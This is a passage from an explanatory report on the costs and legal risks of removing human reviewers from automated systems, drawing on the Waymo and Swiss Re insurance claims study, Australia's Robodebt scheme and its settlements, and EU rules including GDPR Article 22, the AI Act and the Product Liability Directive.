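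None of these forms or policies sets a published price for human review. A firm would plausibly pay more for insurance after dismissing its reviewers, but this is an inference from how insurers treat other safeguards. Many cyber insurers, for example, expect customers to protect logins with a second code. An insurer might also decide that good test results are better evidence than a reviewer who approves nearly everything. Before cutting reviewers, a firm could ask its broker for two quotes, one with them and one without.

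### Insurance claims against Waymo

Removing people can also lower liability costs if the software makes fewer harmful mistakes than they do. The best insurance evidence comes from a study by Waymo and Swiss Re, which insures other insurers. The study compared liability claims against Waymo's driverless cars with claims against human drivers, using Swiss Re's records of more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles.

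Waymo (2024) reports that its cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars over 25.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They also did better than recent human-driven cars with driver assistance, a tougher comparison because those cars can brake automatically and warn their drivers.

| Claims over 25.3 million miles | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Reduction | Rough 95% range |
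|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% | 78–95% |
| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 | 92% | 72–99% |

The ranges in the last column reflect only chance variation in Waymo's small number of claims. Even at the bottom of each range, Waymo had less than a third of the claims expected of human drivers.

Waymo helped write the study and benefits from the result. Liability claims are an imperfect guide to who caused a crash, and some take years to settle. The sample was also too small to compare deaths, which occur on American roads about once every 80 million miles driven. By early 2026, Waymo's fleet was covering 25 million miles in about six weeks, so a new comparison could be far more precise and include cities that are harder to drive in.

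The saving on claims is small compared with the driver's wage. If an injury claim costs $30,000 and a property claim $6,000, avoiding 24 injury claims and 69 property claims would save $1.13 million, or about 4.5 cents a mile. A driver who earns $30 an hour and averages 15 mph costs $2 a mile. Better safety therefore adds only about 2% to the saving on wages, although it is the main benefit for the people who would have been injured.

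Average claims also understate the risk to the business. One crash led Cruise to halt its whole service, and insurance would not normally replace the lost revenue. Waymo's results do not show that a firm can safely remove a reviewer from weaker software, because Waymo replaced the driver with a system that crashes less and kept remote agents to help it. The MASAI screening trial also kept at least one radiologist on every scan. If a hospital or a taxi company can show that its new process makes fewer harmful errors than the old one, removing people may improve its legal position.

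### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a rare case in which both the expected savings and the eventual cost are public. From 2015 to 2019, the government used an automated process to claim back supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that a Royal Commission, a public inquiry, found that the process followed fixed business rules and was "extremely rigid". It did not use machine learning, but the government removed people who had been checking a computer's results, so the financial lesson applies to AI as well.

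Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared with tax records. Officers then reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces much of the inquiry's overview, an officer examined the file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required employers to provide detailed pay records. The department could demand money only after these checks.

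Under Robodebt, the department planned to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years. It sent each person a letter asking them to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply, or could not prove what they had earned, the system took the income reported by their employer and spread it evenly over the period. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. From September 2016, the system sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files officers had reviewed in a year.

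The arithmetic was wrong for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The system would divide her annual income of A$26,000 by 26 and treat her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had truthfully reported earning nothing. It would then calculate that she had been overpaid and demand money back, often with a 10% penalty. The law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight, and an officer who asked her employer for payslips would have seen that she earned nothing while claiming them.

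The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure, and later extended the scheme to more tax years. Ikonomou, Osborne and Brown put the scheme's total intended savings at A$4.7 billion in *Robodebt prosecutions loom after 'gross betrayal'*. The next table combines that figure with the later settlement and the inquiry's accounts, which the prime minister read out in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

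| | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Savings planned | 4,700 |
| Savings achieved | 406 |
| Cost of running, suspending and winding back the scheme | 971 |
| Net cost, as of July 2023 | 565 |
| Second settlement, including legal and administrative costs | up to 549 |
| Net cost including the second settlement | up to 1,114 |

The scheme therefore achieved less than 9% of its planned savings and cost more than twice what it saved, even before the second settlement. In the outline of its report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme refers to the "unreality" of the projected savings.

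The government reached the second settlement in September 2025. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gives the total as A$548.5 million, made up of A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. Rowland said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that it would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the court approved it in June 2026, and payments for people who need an individual assessment will not begin until mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

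*Accountability and justice* estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, and that 381,000 of them repaid almost A$752 million of that total. The government refunded what people had paid and cancelled the rest, roughly A$980 million. Neither amount was a true loss to the government, because it had never been entitled to the money. The Conversation reports that the first settlement added A$112 million in interest.

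The net cost of A$1.11 billion comes to about A$1,285 for each of the 866,857 cases in the original plan, enough to pay an officer for 21 hours of work per case at an assumed A$60 an hour. But checking every case by hand would probably have been a poor investment too. The inquiry thought the 20,000 files officers already reviewed each year had probably yielded most of the money the department could recover. The old system had concentrated human checks on the riskiest cases, and there was much less left to find than the government believed.

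The missing human check explains only part of the harm Robodebt caused. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the inquiry's finding that removing the human element "was a key factor in the harm it did". But officials had run a manual version in 2015 that also relied on tax data when people did not respond. In 2017 the minister, Alan Tudge, restored a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The scheme was still unlawful, because an officer who follows an unlawful rule produces an unlawful debt. The department had lost a check in which somebody looked for the real payslips.

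Officials also knew about the problem early. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One intentionally misled another department while it was preparing the proposal for cabinet, and the other intentionally misled the ombudsman investigating the scheme in 2017.

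The delay made the repeated fault much more expensive. By late January 2017, when newspapers were already widely reporting false debts, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people. The total eventually reached 433,000, so the government could probably have spared most of them by stopping then, as the inquiry said it should have. The scheme continued until 2019, when the government's solicitor-general advised that aspects of averaging broke the law.

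The financial figures leave out the worst harm. The inquiry heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the scheme pursued them. It did not try to put a price on the scheme's wider effects on society.

### What European law requires

Some laws require human involvement whether or not it saves money. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation may automate such decisions if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must let people ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. As with the Digital Services Act's rule on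 complaints, the cost then depends mainly on how many people object.

A token reviewer may not satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam found that Uber's employees had played little more than a symbolic part in blocking the accounts of drivers whom software suspected of fraud. In the same year, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. A firm that employs someone just to click "approve" could therefore pay their wages and still face legal risk. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

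Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems the law classes as high-risk, including many used in recruitment, credit scoring and welfare. Their makers must design them so that people can understand their limits, resist automation bias, override their results and stop them. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these duties from August of that year to December 2, 2027 for most listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

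Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, but it does not generally require a person to approve every decision. A firm could comply by having trained staff who monitor results, review exceptions and can shut the system down. The main exception is identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A scheme like Robodebt might fall outside the AI Act, since the Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Article 22 of the GDPR does not exclude such software, because it applies to automated processing of any kind.

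The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation from the maker without proving negligence. They must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it when it appears likely. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, through laws that each member country must pass.

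The directive also limits a maker's ability to use a reviewer as a moral crumple zone. If defective software and a doctor's mistake together injure a patient, the maker cannot reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the doctor, though it may be able to recover some of the money from the doctor or hospital later. Makers may respond by charging more for software that hospitals intend to use without a second reader, or by forbidding that use in the contract.

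The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so someone who wrongly lost a benefit or a loan would have to rely on other laws. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over negligent use of AI. Claims against a firm that removed its reviewers therefore depend largely on each country's rules about reasonable care.
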